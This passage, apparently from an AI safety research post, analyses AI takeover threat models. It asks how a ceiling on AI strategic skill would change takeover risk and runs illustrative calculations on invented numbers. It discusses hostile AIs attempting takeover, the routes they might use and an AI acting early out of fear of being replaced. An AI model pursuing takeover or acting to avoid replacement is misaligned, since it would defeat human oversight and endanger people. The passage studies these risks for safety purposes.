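If a failed attempt would teach people nothing, the total risk of takeover is 43%. The clumsy attempt lowers the total risk if its failure would bring the later risk below about 37%. By these invented numbers, even a modest lesson would be enough. But the calculation ignores deaths in the failed attempt, and people might learn the wrong lesson. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that defenders will respond to AI cyberattacks by using more AI. If governments responded to a failed takeover in the same way, they might give the next hostile AI the access it needed.

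### A permanent ceiling and a delay

So far we have assumed that the ceiling is permanent. Lee thought that an AI poor at strategy might build a second AI that was much better at it. The second might have bad aims because the first made unwise decisions while building it. The ceiling would then delay the danger, and its value would depend on how people used the extra time.

In the table's invented example, the risk of takeover is 2% a year without a ceiling and 1.1% with one, a reduction of 45%.

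| Case | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2% | 45% |
| Permanent ceiling | 1.1% | 28% |
| Ceiling for ten years, time wasted | 1.1%, then 2% | 40% |
| Ceiling for ten years, time well used | 1.1%, then 1% | 27% |

A ten-year delay lowers the risk by only about five percentage points if people waste it. If they use the time to halve the later risk, the delay helps slightly more than a permanent ceiling under which they make no progress. Even under a permanent ceiling, a yearly risk of 1.1% would add up to 67% over a century. The calculation favors the delay in one respect, because defenders would have to make their progress while their AI advisers were also under the ceiling.

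*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that weaker AI systems might be extremely useful for improving alignment research, computer security and possibly cooperation between people before more powerful systems arrive. Much of the security work is verifiable, so a ceiling on AI skill in domains without verifiers would hardly slow it. But the benefit depends on people using those systems for safety, and safety work gets only a small share of Anthropic's research computing.

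People might not know whether a ceiling was permanent, because one that lasted ten years would look the same in its fifth year. Lee suspected that studying other people's successes and failures could make an AI only somewhat wiser, because people mostly pass on unusual stories and ones that support their beliefs. Seth Herd, who replied to him, thought that AI could learn from this record much as people do, and faster in some respects. If governments thought the ceiling was permanent, they might put AI in charge of weapons, believing it could never outthink their generals. If the ceiling then ended, the AI would already control the weapons.

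A temporary ceiling would also affect whether an AI waits to act. Greenblatt points out that fear of replacement can push an AI to act early, and this pressure would be stronger if the replacement would also be a better strategist. But an AI might wait if it thought its successor would share its aims.

### A ceiling below expert level

A ceiling well below the level of the best human experts would make all the routes harder. Suppose it cuts an AI's chances of success on the three invented routes by 95%, 70% and 50%. Even an AI that picks its best route would then succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%. The ceiling would also weaken defenders, but that would have to double the remaining risk to cancel the reduction.

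That loss would also be larger because the AIs would not meet Redwood Research's target for taking over safety work. Redwood Research suggests that people could make the strategic decisions themselves until later AIs were good enough. Relying on human judgement gives defenders an advantage because they can consult experts openly, while a hostile AI with poor judgement would have to hire or trick experts without letting them guess the purpose. But it would also be slower. Redwood Research expects human work to become uncompetitive quickly once AIs can do the rest, so a company that waited for human strategists might fall behind one that didn't.

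A ceiling slightly below the level of top experts might be the worst case. An AI at that level could be good enough to run factories and win contracts for a robot army, but not good enough for people to trust it with alignment research. Redwood Research considers it unlikely but possible that AI could take over before it could do all the safety work, because takeover may not require every skill that safety research does. With a ceiling at this height, the period in which AI could take over but not do all the safety work would last until people finished the research themselves or AI improved past the ceiling.
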